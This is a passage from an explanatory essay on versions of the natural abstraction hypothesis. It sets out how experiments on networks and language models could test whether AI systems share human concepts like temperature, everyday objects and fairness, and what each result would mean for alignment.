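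| Everyday objects | Networks of different designs, trained on video and sound without text or labels, single out the kinds of things people name | They represent named kinds no better than invented kinds that are equally common and equally easy to tell apart | Moderate |
| One training distribution | Models trained on similar text have matching variables for its concepts, including "promise" and "fairness", and use them in similar ways | Changing the variable alters one model's judgements, but changing its counterpart doesn't alter another's | Large for similar models, uncertain for others |

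The version about physical quantities is the most likely to be true. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI alignment, has said it wouldn't be surprising if an AI system had distinct thoughts about electrons, but it might have no notion of "easy to understand". Part of this version follows almost directly from the mathematics, because any latent that mediates between two distant chunks of gas must roughly contain their temperature. An experiment would therefore mainly test whether the temperature is in a form that people can find. Success would be reassuring, but its relevance to human goals would be limited because few of them are about temperature.

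The version about a single training distribution covers the concepts that matter most for alignment, and researchers can test it on existing language models. But it could be true even if the world favours no particular concepts, since the models could have learned the same ones from the same authors. It also gives no assurance about a system that later learns from its own experiments, or about cases where people's values differ from what they write about them.

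The version about everyday objects keeps most of the original idea, and an experiment could clearly refute it. Researchers would have to publish the list of named and invented kinds, the networks and a minimum level of capability before the experiment, so that they could not blame a bad result on the sensors or the choice of concepts. If this version passed, it would help people specify goals and limits involving people, buildings or animals, but not fairness. If it failed, temperature could still be a natural abstraction, but there would be much less reason to expect an AI system to share concepts like "tree" unless it had learned them from us.
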